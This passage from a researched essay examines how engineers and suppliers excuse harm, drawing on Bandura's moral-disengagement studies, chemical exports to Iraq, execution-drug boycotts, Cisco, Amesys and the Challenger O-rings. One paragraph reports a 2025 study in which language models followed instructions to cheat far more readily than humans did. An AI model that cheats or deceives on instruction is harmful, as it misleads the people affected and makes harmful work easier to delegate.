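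Terpil could not have run this business alone. Other people manufactured the weapons, stored them, obtained export licences and shipped them, and Bandura describes most of these people as respectable and otherwise considerate. Once a job has become routine, he argues, people pay attention to doing it efficiently and stop asking whether it is right. He gives the example of a prison guard who strapped the condemned person's legs to the chair at 126 executions by gas. The guard said he was not the executioner. At first he thought about the work when he got home, but in the end it was "just another job".

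Milgram's agentic state cannot explain why some people work hard without instructions. Bandura attributes their effort to a strong sense of duty to their superiors, combined with no feeling of responsibility for the people they harm. This describes Kurt Prüfer well.

### Shared responsibility and dehumanised victims

Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested two of the mechanisms together in a 1975 experiment, which Bandura describes in his 1999 article. Participants acted as supervisors of a group solving problems. On ten occasions when the group performed badly, the supervisors chose how strong an electric shock it should receive, though nobody actually received one. Some supervisors were personally responsible for the level they chose, while others shared the decision with fellow supervisors. The researchers also described the problem solvers to some supervisors in humane terms,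 to others as like animals, and to the rest not at all.

Supervisors gave stronger shocks when they shared the decision and when the people being shocked had been described as like animals. They gave the strongest shocks when both conditions applied. Even when punishment reliably improved performance, supervisors were reluctant to use strong shocks on people described in humane terms. When punishment usually made performance worse, they sharply increased the shocks given to the dehumanised group, apparently because they took its failure to improve as further proof that it deserved them.

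The researchers controlled both whether responsibility was shared and how the people being shocked were described, so this is good evidence that each can make people harsher. It is weaker evidence for the mental process that Bandura proposes. Supervisors who shared responsibility for shocking dehumanised people often justified their actions, and supervisors who were personally responsible for shocking people described in humane terms rarely did, but the first group also had more to justify. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) conceded that laboratory researchers had until then presumed that self-excusing led to the harm, because nobody could measure self-excusing.

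To fill this gap, they developed a questionnaire with 32 statements, four for each mechanism, and gave it to 799 schoolchildren near Rome. Children who accepted more of the excuses were more aggressive and felt less guilt. Moral justification and disparaging the victims seemed to contribute most. If that were also true of engineers, it would count against explanations that rely mainly on the division of labour. But a child who hits a classmate faces the victim and acts alone, so the finding may not apply to a supply chain.

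### Harmful industries and their documents

In *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, White, Bandura and Bero (2009) studied four industries whose products or production methods damage people's health: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a chemical used to make plastic) and the industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. They searched internal papers and public statements about the industries' research for mechanisms of moral disengagement, and found that each industry used all but one of them.

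The similarity is striking because tobacco and lead have so little in common. It suggests that companies do not need a special ideology to produce these arguments, and that a harmful product and a reason to keep selling it may be enough. But public statements are poor evidence of what anyone believed. A company facing regulation has a motive to dispute the harm, and a lawyer or publicist can write the argument without needing it to ease their own conscience. The study is therefore better evidence of which excuses were available to employees than of whether any particular chemist relied on them.

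Bandura mentions tobacco company chemists who found that ammonia speeds up the body's absorption of nicotine, and other researchers who genetically engineered a tobacco plant with twice the usual nicotine. Both groups presumably saw their results as technical successes.

### Measuring excuses at work

Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues (2024) write in *The suspension of morality in organisations* that earlier researchers, including Ogunfowora and colleagues in a 2022 meta-analysis, recognised personal moral disengagement as a key driver of misconduct at work. Fida and colleagues argue that employees also learn excuses from their workplace, which they call organisational moral disengagement. The term means the shared perception within an organisation of how its members suspend ordinary moral standards.

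They measure it by asking employees how far they agree with statements about their employer. One is that responsibilities are often split up so that nobody can be held accountable. Another begins "The end users are just faceless numbers to us". An employee can personally reject all these ideas and still report that they are normal in the office, so the results can differ from the employee's own attitudes. In practice the two overlap a lot. In a sample of 301 British workers, their correlation was 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match.

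Ten months later, 199 of these workers answered questions about their own conduct. The more morally disengaged they had thought their organisation, the more willing they were to do something unethical for its benefit, such as misrepresenting the truth to make it look good. The correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.35 for their own moral disengagement. After the researchers took personal disengagement into account, the organisational measure explained a modest extra 5 per cent of the differences in willingness between people.

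Fida and colleagues then surveyed 3,050 workers at 113 companies in Italy. Organisational disengagement was again associated with willingness to act unethically for the company, and also with staying silent about wrongdoing. The correlation with silence was only 0.15 among individual workers, but 0.38 when the researchers compared whole companies.

The same survey found that organisational disengagement was lower in companies with anonymous channels for reporting wrongdoing but higher in companies with a code of conduct. The researchers suggest that some codes may be a façade. Companies with a history of misconduct might also be more likely to adopt one. Neither link is strong. The simple correlations, −0.19 for reporting channels and 0.13 for codes, were not statistically significant, and the associations became significant only in the full statistical model. The survey therefore does not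 show that codes do damage, though it gives no reason to think that writing one will help.

Fida and colleagues recommend ethics training, simpler supply chains and making users seem less anonymous to staff. The suggestions are sensible, but none of the four studies tested whether they would change anyone's behaviour or what a company sells.

### Cause or excuse?

Most of the workplace evidence is correlational. Employees who report many excuses also report more misconduct, but pressure from a manager might produce both. Some of the questions also overlap. The organisational questionnaire includes the statement that glossing over facts to customers is standard practice, and people who agree with it would be expected to be more willing to misrepresent the truth for their employer. That willingness was measured by asking people what they would do, so the researchers did not observe anybody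 lying to a customer.

There is also some confusion about what the questionnaires measure. Bandura's theory describes a process in which a person with normal moral standards switches them off for a particular act. A questionnaire that asks which excuses someone generally accepts measures something more like a personality trait. An engineer could score low on it and still find an excuse for a harmful act when a large order arrives. Fida and colleagues raise the possibility that personal disengagement is a fairly stable disposition.

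The most important objection for the history of suppliers concerns timing. Bandura holds that people usually justify harmful conduct to themselves before they engage in it. But people may also make excuses afterwards, to live with something terrible they have done or to persuade a court. Ludwig Topf and Prüfer gave their explanations after the camps had been liberated, and Terpil was talking about deals he had already made. Any of them could have arrived at his excuse after the conduct it was supposed to explain.

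In another British sample, Fida and colleagues found that organisational disengagement predicted workers' willingness to act unethically five months later, even after allowing for their initial willingness. This makes it less likely that the excuses merely followed the conduct, but it doesn't rule out some other cause, and only 154 of the original 297 workers completed the second survey.

Dated documents such as Sander's letter of September 1942 are better evidence. His firm had already supplied many other ovens to the SS, so he may have been justifying those as well, but the letter shows that one engineer had his excuse ready before the next contract. An excuse made after one harmful act can make another easier, and this probably happens often in a business with repeat customers.

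### The chance of being decisive

Experiments that change how people share or delegate a decision avoid the problem of timing, because the researcher assigns each participant to a situation. They also help test the replaceability argument, which depends on how likely one person's refusal is to change the outcome.

Suppose a manager needs one engineer to do a harmful job and will ask each qualified engineer until one agrees. An engineer who refuses prevents the job only if all the others refuse too. If each of the others has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the rest do, the chance that they all refuse is 0.7 with one other engineer and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, with three.

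| Qualified engineers | Chance that one engineer's refusal is decisive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.5% |

Darley and Latané's formula also applies here, but with the opposite effect. Someone having a seizure needs only one willing witness to get help, so a larger group may be no worse for the victim. But when a harmful job needs only one willing engineer, a larger pool of engineers is worse for the victims, even if most of the engineers are decent people. With eight engineers who would each probably refuse, the job still gets done about 94 per cent of the time.

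The engineers in the example decide independently, which makes refusal look more hopeless than it may be. If the first refusals encouraged the others, raising each engineer's chance of refusing to 90 per cent, the chance that one engineer's refusal would be decisive among eight would rise from 8 to 48 per cent. The engineers in the example are also equally good and equally quick, whereas Prüfer designed every oven that Topf supplied to the camps, and perhaps only Sander could have replaced him within the firm. That puts Prüfer near the top of the table, although the SS could also have turned to Kori.

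Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied a decision with the same structure in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). In one condition, each participant chose alone between receiving money and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. In another, participants decided in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one member took the money. Significantly more people chose the money in the groups. Each member could reason that somebody else would probably take it anyway, a belief that would come true if enough people acted on it.

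The participants' reasoning was weaker than it looks, even for someone who cares only about results. A decisive group member would save eight mice rather than one. With the 8 per cent chance from the table, refusing would save about 0.66 of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for a person deciding alone. That reduces the reason to refuse by about a third, not by a factor of twelve. Similarly, an engineer on a big project may have little chance of stopping it, but the harm at stake may also be much greater.

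### Handing the decision to someone else

Delegation can protect people from blame even when everybody can see what they are doing. For *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people in groups of four. The first player could give everybody five points, or give nine each to themselves and the second player and one each to the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second, who had just as much to gain from the unfair division. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to punish the other players.

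When the second player chose the unfair division, the punishment fell mostly on that player rather than the first. First players seem to have expected this, because they delegated more often when punishment was possible. A company that leaves the unpleasant part of a contract to an integrator may avoid blame in the same way, whether or not anyone there planned it. However, the experiment measured blame from the people who lost out, and a court with access to the company's files might be more likely to hold the company responsible.

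Nils Köbis and colleagues replaced the second player with software in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants reported die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they made the report themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they gave an AI system a general goal on a scale between accuracy and profit. They could ask for more profit without telling the machine to lie, much as a manager can demand results without asking how the staff will get them.

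The researchers also had people write instructions for human agents and for large language models. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models obeyed far more often than the humans did. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, but an agent that rarely refuses makes each engineer easier to replace. If the manager in the example could also give the job to a program with only a 10 per cent chance of refusing, any given engineer's chance of being decisive would fall from about 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

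## Attempts to cut off supply, from 1970

A refusal to supply should work best when the customer has no other supplier. In 1970 Polaroid, a camera company in Massachusetts, was the only maker of instant film. Its managers therefore had unusual power over customers who needed identity photographs quickly, including the government of South Africa.

### Polaroid and the passbooks

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule and racial segregation, Black people had to carry passbooks that controlled where they could live and work. In 1970 two Black employees of Polaroid, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, discovered that the government was using the company's products to make the passbook photographs. According to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, they then founded the movement of that name. The discovery was especially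 awkward for Polaroid because its founder, Edwin Land, wanted it to look progressive. Moya Magazine's *The Labour of Solidarity* describes how the company had made a point of hiring Black staff after Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination in 1968. By 1971 Black employees made up a tenth of the workforce.

Hunter and Williams had no authority over sales, so they turned to publicity. In a leaflet, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement demanded that the company publicly condemn apartheid in both the United States and South Africa and give its South African profits to African liberation movements. On 27 October 1970, the movement called for a worldwide boycott until Polaroid stopped all sales in South Africa.

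Polaroid sent a small group of employees to investigate, then decided to stay in South Africa. It said it would stop selling to the government, and it announced a one-year "experiment" to improve pay and conditions for Black workers at Frank & Hirsch, its local distributor. According to Jones's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, the company advertised the decision in twenty Black weekly newspapers as well as the *New York Times* and the *Boston Globe*.

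On 3 February 1971 Hunter and Williams testified against Polaroid at the United Nations. Williams had already left the company, and Polaroid soon suspended Hunter without pay and then dismissed her. She later worked in schools. The campaign continued, and in a press release of October 1971, printed in Science for the People's *Press Release from Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* (1972), it claimed that the boycott had cost Polaroid $15 million in sales. That figure is hard to trust because the campaigners attributed the whole loss to the boycott, although the United States had just been through a recession.

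The ban on government sales largely failed. In November 1977 Indrus Naidoo, a former employee of Frank & Hirsch, revealed that the distributor had secretly kept supplying the government, delivering film in unmarked boxes and billing through a Johannesburg pharmacy. The *Boston Globe* published the story, and Polaroid ended its business with the distributor almost immediately.

For about six years, Polaroid's promise changed the paperwork more than the supply. The company may well have believed its distributor, but it left enforcement to that firm, which profited from the sales. Polaroid's own investigators had spent their visit looking at wages and opinions, but it was someone who had worked at the distributor who found out what was happening.

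Polaroid's withdrawal in 1977 had a lasting effect on supply, but it is much less clear that it helped anyone who had to carry a passbook. South Africa had issued passbooks since the 1950s, before Polaroid sold its identity-card system, and could still make them with ordinary photographs, though more slowly. The pass laws remained in force until 1986. The campaign probably had a larger effect on other American companies, which came under similar pressure to leave South Africa in the following years, though it is very difficult to say how much of that pressure began with the two Polaroid employees in Massachusetts.

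### Chemicals for Iraq

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in some inks and textile dyes. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, meaning that the gas can be made from it. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq bought precursors from Western companies through a state body that claimed to produce pesticides. The Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum sold about 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol for Iraq in 1983. The subsidiary became suspicious of a second large order and turned it down in 1984.

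The major producer's refusal was sensible, but Iraq got round it. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of it over the next few years. He manufactured none of it himself, but as a middleman he let Iraq buy without giving its name to producers who might have refused it.

United Nations investigators confirmed in March 1984 that Iran's soldiers had been attacked with chemical weapons. Several governments then restricted exports of precursors, but each had its own list, so a buyer could look for the country with the weakest rules. In June 1985 Australia brought 15 countries together to agree on common controls. The Australia Group has no treaty and cannot punish anyone. Its members keep a shared list of chemicals and equipment, and each decides on its own export licences. They also tell each other when they refuse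 a licence, and a member that wants to approve essentially the same sale must first consult the one that refused it.

This last rule counters the replaceability argument. A company or government that turns down an order on principle has reason to resent a competitor who takes it. If every country with a capable supplier agrees not to undercut the others, "somebody else will sell it" stops being true. But the agreement has to include nearly all of those countries, and it came too late for Iraq's victims. Van Anraat was still delivering in 1988, the year Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed up to 5,000 people.

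### How end-use control works, and where it leaks

End-use control is a legal or contractual limit on who may receive a product and what they may do with it. In a typical export system, the seller checks whether the product is on a control list. If it is, the seller applies for a licence and names the buyer and the final user. The final user signs a statement about the intended use and promises not to resell the goods. Officials compare the application with intelligence reports and earlier refusals, then approve it, reject it or attach conditions. Sometimes they visit the customer later to see where the goods went. Many countries also have a "catch-all" rule, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that they are meant for weapons.

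The obvious weakness is that the whole procedure depends on a statement by the person with most reason to lie. A middleman can name a harmless textile factory as the user and redirect the shipment at a port. By the time an inspector arrives, a chemical may no longer exist in its original form. Machines are easier to control because they stay in one place and need spare parts, and software that requires updates or a connection to the supplier should be easier still, at least in principle. (Contract terms on the use of AI models depend on the same idea.)

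The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, added checks at the factory. It bans chemical weapons and sorts precursors into schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A plant that makes more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, and international inspectors may visit a plant that makes more than ten. Members may not trade thiodiglycol with countries outside the treaty. A trader in van Anraat's position would now have to explain why one country's declared exports were missing from another country's imports.

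But no list can cover every chemical useful for making weapons without severely disrupting ordinary industry. Isopropanol, a common solvent and an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin, is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The European Union restricted its sale to Syria in 2013, but three Belgian companies shipped about 168 tonnes of it between 2014 and 2016, mostly to Syria and partly to Lebanon.

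The companies said they had declared the shipments to customs and had not known they needed a licence. A court in Antwerp convicted them in 2019. Nobody has shown that their isopropanol went into a weapon, but the case suggests that controls are unreliable when they depend on a shipping clerk recognising a forbidden combination of product and destination.

Dutch police arrested van Anraat in 2004, long after the gas attacks. He had lived in Baghdad until the American invasion of 2003. He told an interviewer that the pictures from Halabja had shocked him, but that he had not given the order. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes. As in the Tesch trial, the product's innocent uses were no defence for a supplier who knew of the harmful one. The judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide because they were not satisfied that he knew of any genocidal intent.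 After appeals, his sentence was sixteen and a half years.

Export controls probably made Iraq's programme slower and more expensive, but they did not prevent the attacks, and Iraq began trying to produce precursors itself. The conviction came 17 years after Halabja, so any benefit would come from deterring other traders, which is hard to measure.

### Execution drugs in the United States

Execution drugs are the clearest test of whether a component maker can control how its product is eventually used, because the manufacturers wanted to stop one use while still selling to hospitals, and every execution leaves a public record. A company that supplies an execution is not in the position of Topf or van Anraat, since capital punishment is lawful in much of the United States and many Americans support it.

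Most states used to begin a lethal injection with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic whose only American maker was Hospira. The company planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it abandoned the product, which cut off the supply to hospitals as well as prisons.

States switched to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold as a treatment for epilepsy. Lundbeck wrote to prisons asking them to stop using it in executions, but they ignored its letters. In July 2011 it began sending the drug through a single distributor and reviewing every order. It refused prisons in states that carried out executions and made other buyers sign a promise not to resell the drug. When Lundbeck sold the product later that year, the new owner had to keep the restrictions.

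In December 2011, the European Union began requiring exporters of certain anaesthetics, including thiopental and pentobarbital, to get permission, which officials would refuse if they had reason to expect that the drugs would be used in an execution. In May 2016, Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, limited sales of seven drugs to selected wholesalers and required government buyers to certify that they wanted the drugs only for medical care. By then, every known manufacturer of an approved drug used in lethal injections had restricted its sale.

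The national totals up to 2015 come from the Associated Press' *US death penalty and execution drugs* (2016). The later ones are counts by the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group that is critical of how states use the death penalty.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 53 | 2013 | 39 | 2020 | 17 |
| 2007 | 42 | 2014 | 35 | 2021 | 11 |
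| 2008 | 37 | 2015 | 28 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2009 | 52 | 2016 | 20 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2017 | 23 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2019 | 22 | 2026 | 41 (to 5 December) |

The totals alone don't show that drug companies caused the fall in executions after 2011. Executions had been declining since 1999, when there were 98. The dip in 2007 and 2008 came from a legal challenge that halted executions for about seven months. The low figures for 2020 and 2021 were due in large part to the pandemic. Texas had not run out of drugs, yet it accounted for the largest part of the drop in 2016, when the total fell from 28 to 20. Texas went from 13 executions to seven that year, according to state records and the Pew Research Center (2016).

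Individual states provide much better evidence. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* reports that Louisiana went 15 years without an execution because it could not get the drugs. It also gives 15 years for South Carolina, but that state resumed executions in September 2024, after 13 years. South Carolina's prison officials said they had made more than 1,300 inquiries to find a supplier. They found one only after the legislature passed a law in 2023 that kept the supplier's identity secret.

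The most impressive case is Ohio, which has not executed anyone since 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, has repeatedly explained that drug companies might stop selling medicines to the state's other institutions if the prisons misused their products. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Executions and Stays 2026* (2026) lists eight Ohio executions scheduled for 2026, all of which DeWine postponed to 2029. A state can look for a substitute if a company withholds only the execution drug, but it cannot easily replace the other medicines the company supplies to its hospitals.

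### What the states used instead

A determined customer can find another supplier quickly, as Missouri did with execution drugs. In October 2013 the state's governor shelved a plan to use propofol, a common anaesthetic, because the European Union might have responded by restricting exports to American hospitals. Less than six weeks later, Missouri executed a man with pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes drugs to order and does not need a manufacturer's finished product. The following February, a pharmacy in Tulsa settled a prisoner's lawsuit by agreeing not to supply the drug for his execution. Missouri found another pharmacy and executed him within ten days.

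The propofol makers had a strong position because there were few of them and hospitals needed their drug. The replaceability argument is most accurate for suppliers like the Tulsa pharmacy, which was one of thousands and whose withdrawal changed almost nothing for the prisoner.

Texas kept using its old stock of pentobarbital for two years after Lundbeck closed its distribution. When that stock expired in 2013, Texas also turned to compounded pentobarbital. Other states switched to different drugs. Several tried midazolam, a sedative, and some of those executions went badly wrong. Florida began using the anaesthetic etomidate, over the objections of the Johnson & Johnson company whose scientists had invented it. Florida was still starting its injections with etomidate in December 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2025* (2025).

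Secrecy laws made all this easier. State officials say the laws protect suppliers from harassment, which is a fair concern. But the laws also prevent a manufacturer from finding out which wholesaler broke its contract, which makes restrictions on resale very hard to enforce. Prisoners also have trouble checking the quality of the drugs. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026) reports that in November 2026 lawyers and a group of state lawmakers asked Indiana's governor to delay Weisheit's execution because of concerns about the drug supplier, but the state went ahead.

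Alabama avoided the drug companies in January 2024 by killing a prisoner with nitrogen, which he breathed through a mask in place of air. Louisiana adopted the method in 2025. Three large nitrogen producers said they would not allow its use in executions, but they have far less control than Lundbeck had, because nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere and is widely used in industry. A court has hindered the method more than the producers have. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Alabama's nitrogen procedure was unconstitutionally cruel and barred the state from using it on Jeffery Lee, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Alabama said it would give him a lethal injection instead, and executed him in September.

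Idaho made the firing squad its main method in July 2026, after spending almost a million dollars on a new execution chamber. Drug companies cannot block this method by refusing to supply drugs. *U.S. military executes Fort Hood shooter by firing squad* (Pantazi, 2026) reports that the US military also used a firing squad on 5 December to execute Nidal Hasan, who murdered 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009.

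The companies' controls changed what prisons could buy, and in a few states they stopped executions for years. Some prisoners are presumably alive because of them. Nationally, the effect did not last. The 47 executions in 2025 were the most since 2009. Florida carried out 19 of them, and the Death Penalty Information Center (2025) notes that the other states' total of 28 was not far above the national total for 2024. Florida also carried out 21 of the first 40 executions in 2026. Once a state has a workable method, the number of executions depends mainly on how many its politicians want.

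Supporters of the death penalty also complain that the boycott pushed states from a reliable anaesthetic to worse methods and made executions more painful. This is partly true, and it is a real drawback of a safeguard that removes only the best version of a product. But it doesn't mean the manufacturers should have kept supplying the drug, because the states chose the substitutes and could have waited, as Ohio did. Nor is the boycott to blame for every failure. In September 2026 Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee. Her lawyers, cited in *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026), think the drug probably pooled in her arms and never properly entered her bloodstream. That could happen with a drug from any source.

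### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Pentobarbital is the same drug whether a hospital or a prison buys it, but the lawsuit against Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, concerned a product the company had allegedly adapted to the customer's purpose.

In 2011, practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999 and has persecuted ever since, sued Cisco and two of its executives. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) describes their claims, which no court has tested at trial. The Chinese authorities wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco allegedly promised to tailor its technology to the campaign against the movement, and won the work. Its engineers in San Jose, California, then designed a system that recognised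 patterns in believers' internet activity, identified individual users and passed the results to the authorities, and they continued to maintain and upgrade it. According to the plaintiffs, officials used information from the system while torturing people to make them renounce their beliefs.

Cisco denies this. It has argued that it sold China the same standard equipment it sold everywhere else, did not customise it for repression and did not operate the networks. If so, Cisco acted like a firm selling ordinary office computers to a police state, which may be distasteful but is very different from designing a tool of persecution.

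Presentations that the Associated Press reviewed make the defence harder to accept as a complete account (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*). In one from 2008, Cisco said that its products could identify more than 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. Others described such material as a "threat". A sales presentation can exaggerate what a product does, and it doesn't prove that engineers built anything special. But it is good evidence that somebody at Cisco knew what this customer wanted and thought it worth advertising.

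On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco without having to decide which account was right. It held that American courts may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law the plaintiffs had relied on. Six justices joined that part of the decision. Eight agreed that a separate law on torture does not allow victims to sue people who only helped the torturer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that Congress, rather than judges, should create such rights, especially where a case might affect foreign policy. She acknowledged that these lawsuits often involve "heinous and inhumane acts". After 15 years without a trial, the claims against Cisco must now be dismissed.

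The ruling concerns who may bring a case in which court, and it does not clear Cisco of the allegations. David Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, objects in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the ruling prevents any effective examination of the allegations under federal law. It also removes a financial risk for other suppliers. Few plaintiffs had won a final judgment under the old statute, but the majority noted that many had obtained large settlements.

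The lawsuit did not interrupt any supply, and by the time it reached the Supreme Court an interruption would have achieved little because China had large surveillance companies of its own. If the plaintiffs are right about the state of Chinese engineering, a refusal to supply could have mattered around 2001. American export rules were little help then, because the restrictions Congress placed on sales of police equipment to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 did not cover ordinary networking gear.

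### Amesys and Nexa

In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to sell Libya, then ruled by the dictator Muammar Gaddafi, a surveillance system for intercepting and analysing communications. The system used deep packet inspection, which examines the content of internet traffic as it passes through a network.

Amesys admits the contract but disputes what the equipment could do, and has said that it did not cover telephone calls (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)*, 2011). The company also argues that it made the deal when France and other Western countries were courting Gaddafi (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*). This second defence deserves some sympathy, because a government that welcomes a dictator to Paris is poorly placed to criticise a company for selling to him.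 But diplomacy did not make Libya's secret police any less brutal, and the engineers knew they were building an interception system for a state with no free courts.

Two human-rights groups filed a criminal complaint in October 2011, after Gaddafi had lost power. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* traces what followed. The prosecutor saw insufficient grounds to investigate, but an investigating judge disagreed. In 2016, dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged, reportedly showing that the services had used the technology extensively to track, arrest and torture opponents. In 2021, judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. In November 2022, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the executives but annulled those against the employees. As of April 2025, a technical expert was examining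 the evidence in the continuing investigation, and nobody had stood trial.

According to *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*, an account by FIDH, one of the groups behind the complaint, the French newspaper *Télérama* reported in 2017 that Amesys had changed its name, to Nexa Technologies, and its shareholders to sell to the Egyptian government. SecurityWeek reported that in 2021 judges charged Nexa's head, Olivier Bohbot, and two other executives with complicity in torture and forced disappearances. Amnesty International called the indictments of the two firms "unprecedented". A charge at this stage of a French case is a formal accusation rather than a finding of guilt, and no court has convicted anyone over the Egyptian sales.

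In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added systems for monitoring internet traffic to its list, and the European Union followed. Exporters of these systems now need a licence, so officials can stop a sale before delivery, which a prosecution cannot do. But officials must be willing to refuse a customer whom their own government may be courting.

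## Engineering firms that drifted into harm, from 1986

Export licences don't prevent harm when the customer doesn't intend any. NASA, the US space agency, wanted its astronauts to return safely, the British Post Office wanted accurate accounts, and buyers of Volkswagen's "clean diesel" cars thought they were buying low-emission cars. Engineers still supplied all three with products that did serious harm, and some knew about the faults years before anyone put a stop to them.

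### The O-rings

Two booster rockets, each built from stacked steel sections, helped launch the space shuttle. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between sections to keep burning gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, won the contract to build the boosters in 1973, mainly because its bid was the lowest. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's evaluators had ranked its proposal last of four for design and development.

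A 1977 test showed that rising pressure pushed the joint open instead of closing it, so the second O-ring might lose contact with the metal just when the first one failed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design in several memos. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could kill the crew, but managers there and at Thiokol kept treating the second ring as a backup.

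Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. When it burned one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, the engineers kept the joint's design and eventually worked out how much burning a ring could survive. They calculated that the gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095. On a flight in April 1985, the gas ate 0.171 inches into a ring in one of the nozzle joints, and that ring never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row.

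Cold made the problem worse. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, the rings were at 53 °F (12 °C) and gas got past the first ring in two of the main joints. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it, which in a launch has to happen in well under a second. At 100 °F the ring kept contact, at 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

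On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure could mean "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but other departments were slow to help it, and in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" In December the company asked NASA to close the O-ring problem on its tracking list, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, who would argue hard against the launch seven weeks later, forwarded the request to NASA.

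### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch of the shuttle Challenger was 26 °F. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, arranged a telephone conference with NASA that evening and faxed over their charts. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53 °F, the lowest temperature at which the O-rings that sealed the motor joints had flown.

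Testimony to the Presidential Commission describes how Thiokol reversed that recommendation. George Hardy of Marshall said that he was "appalled" by it, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and gave up when they saw that the managers weren't listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. The senior manager present, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch.

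In Milgram's laboratory, two defiant colleagues were usually enough to make a participant stop. Boisjoly and Thompson could not stop the Challenger launch because the managers they defied had the authority to decide without them.

Explaining his judgement later, Lund said Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that its rockets were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove whether the joint would fail or hold, so whichever side had to supply proof would lose. NASA normally put that burden on the people who wanted to fly, and Lund said he did not notice the reversal until days afterwards.

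The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather, and saw no pattern. They left out the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63 °F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66 °F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the results makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, but it was still reason enough to accept a delay of only a few hours or days.

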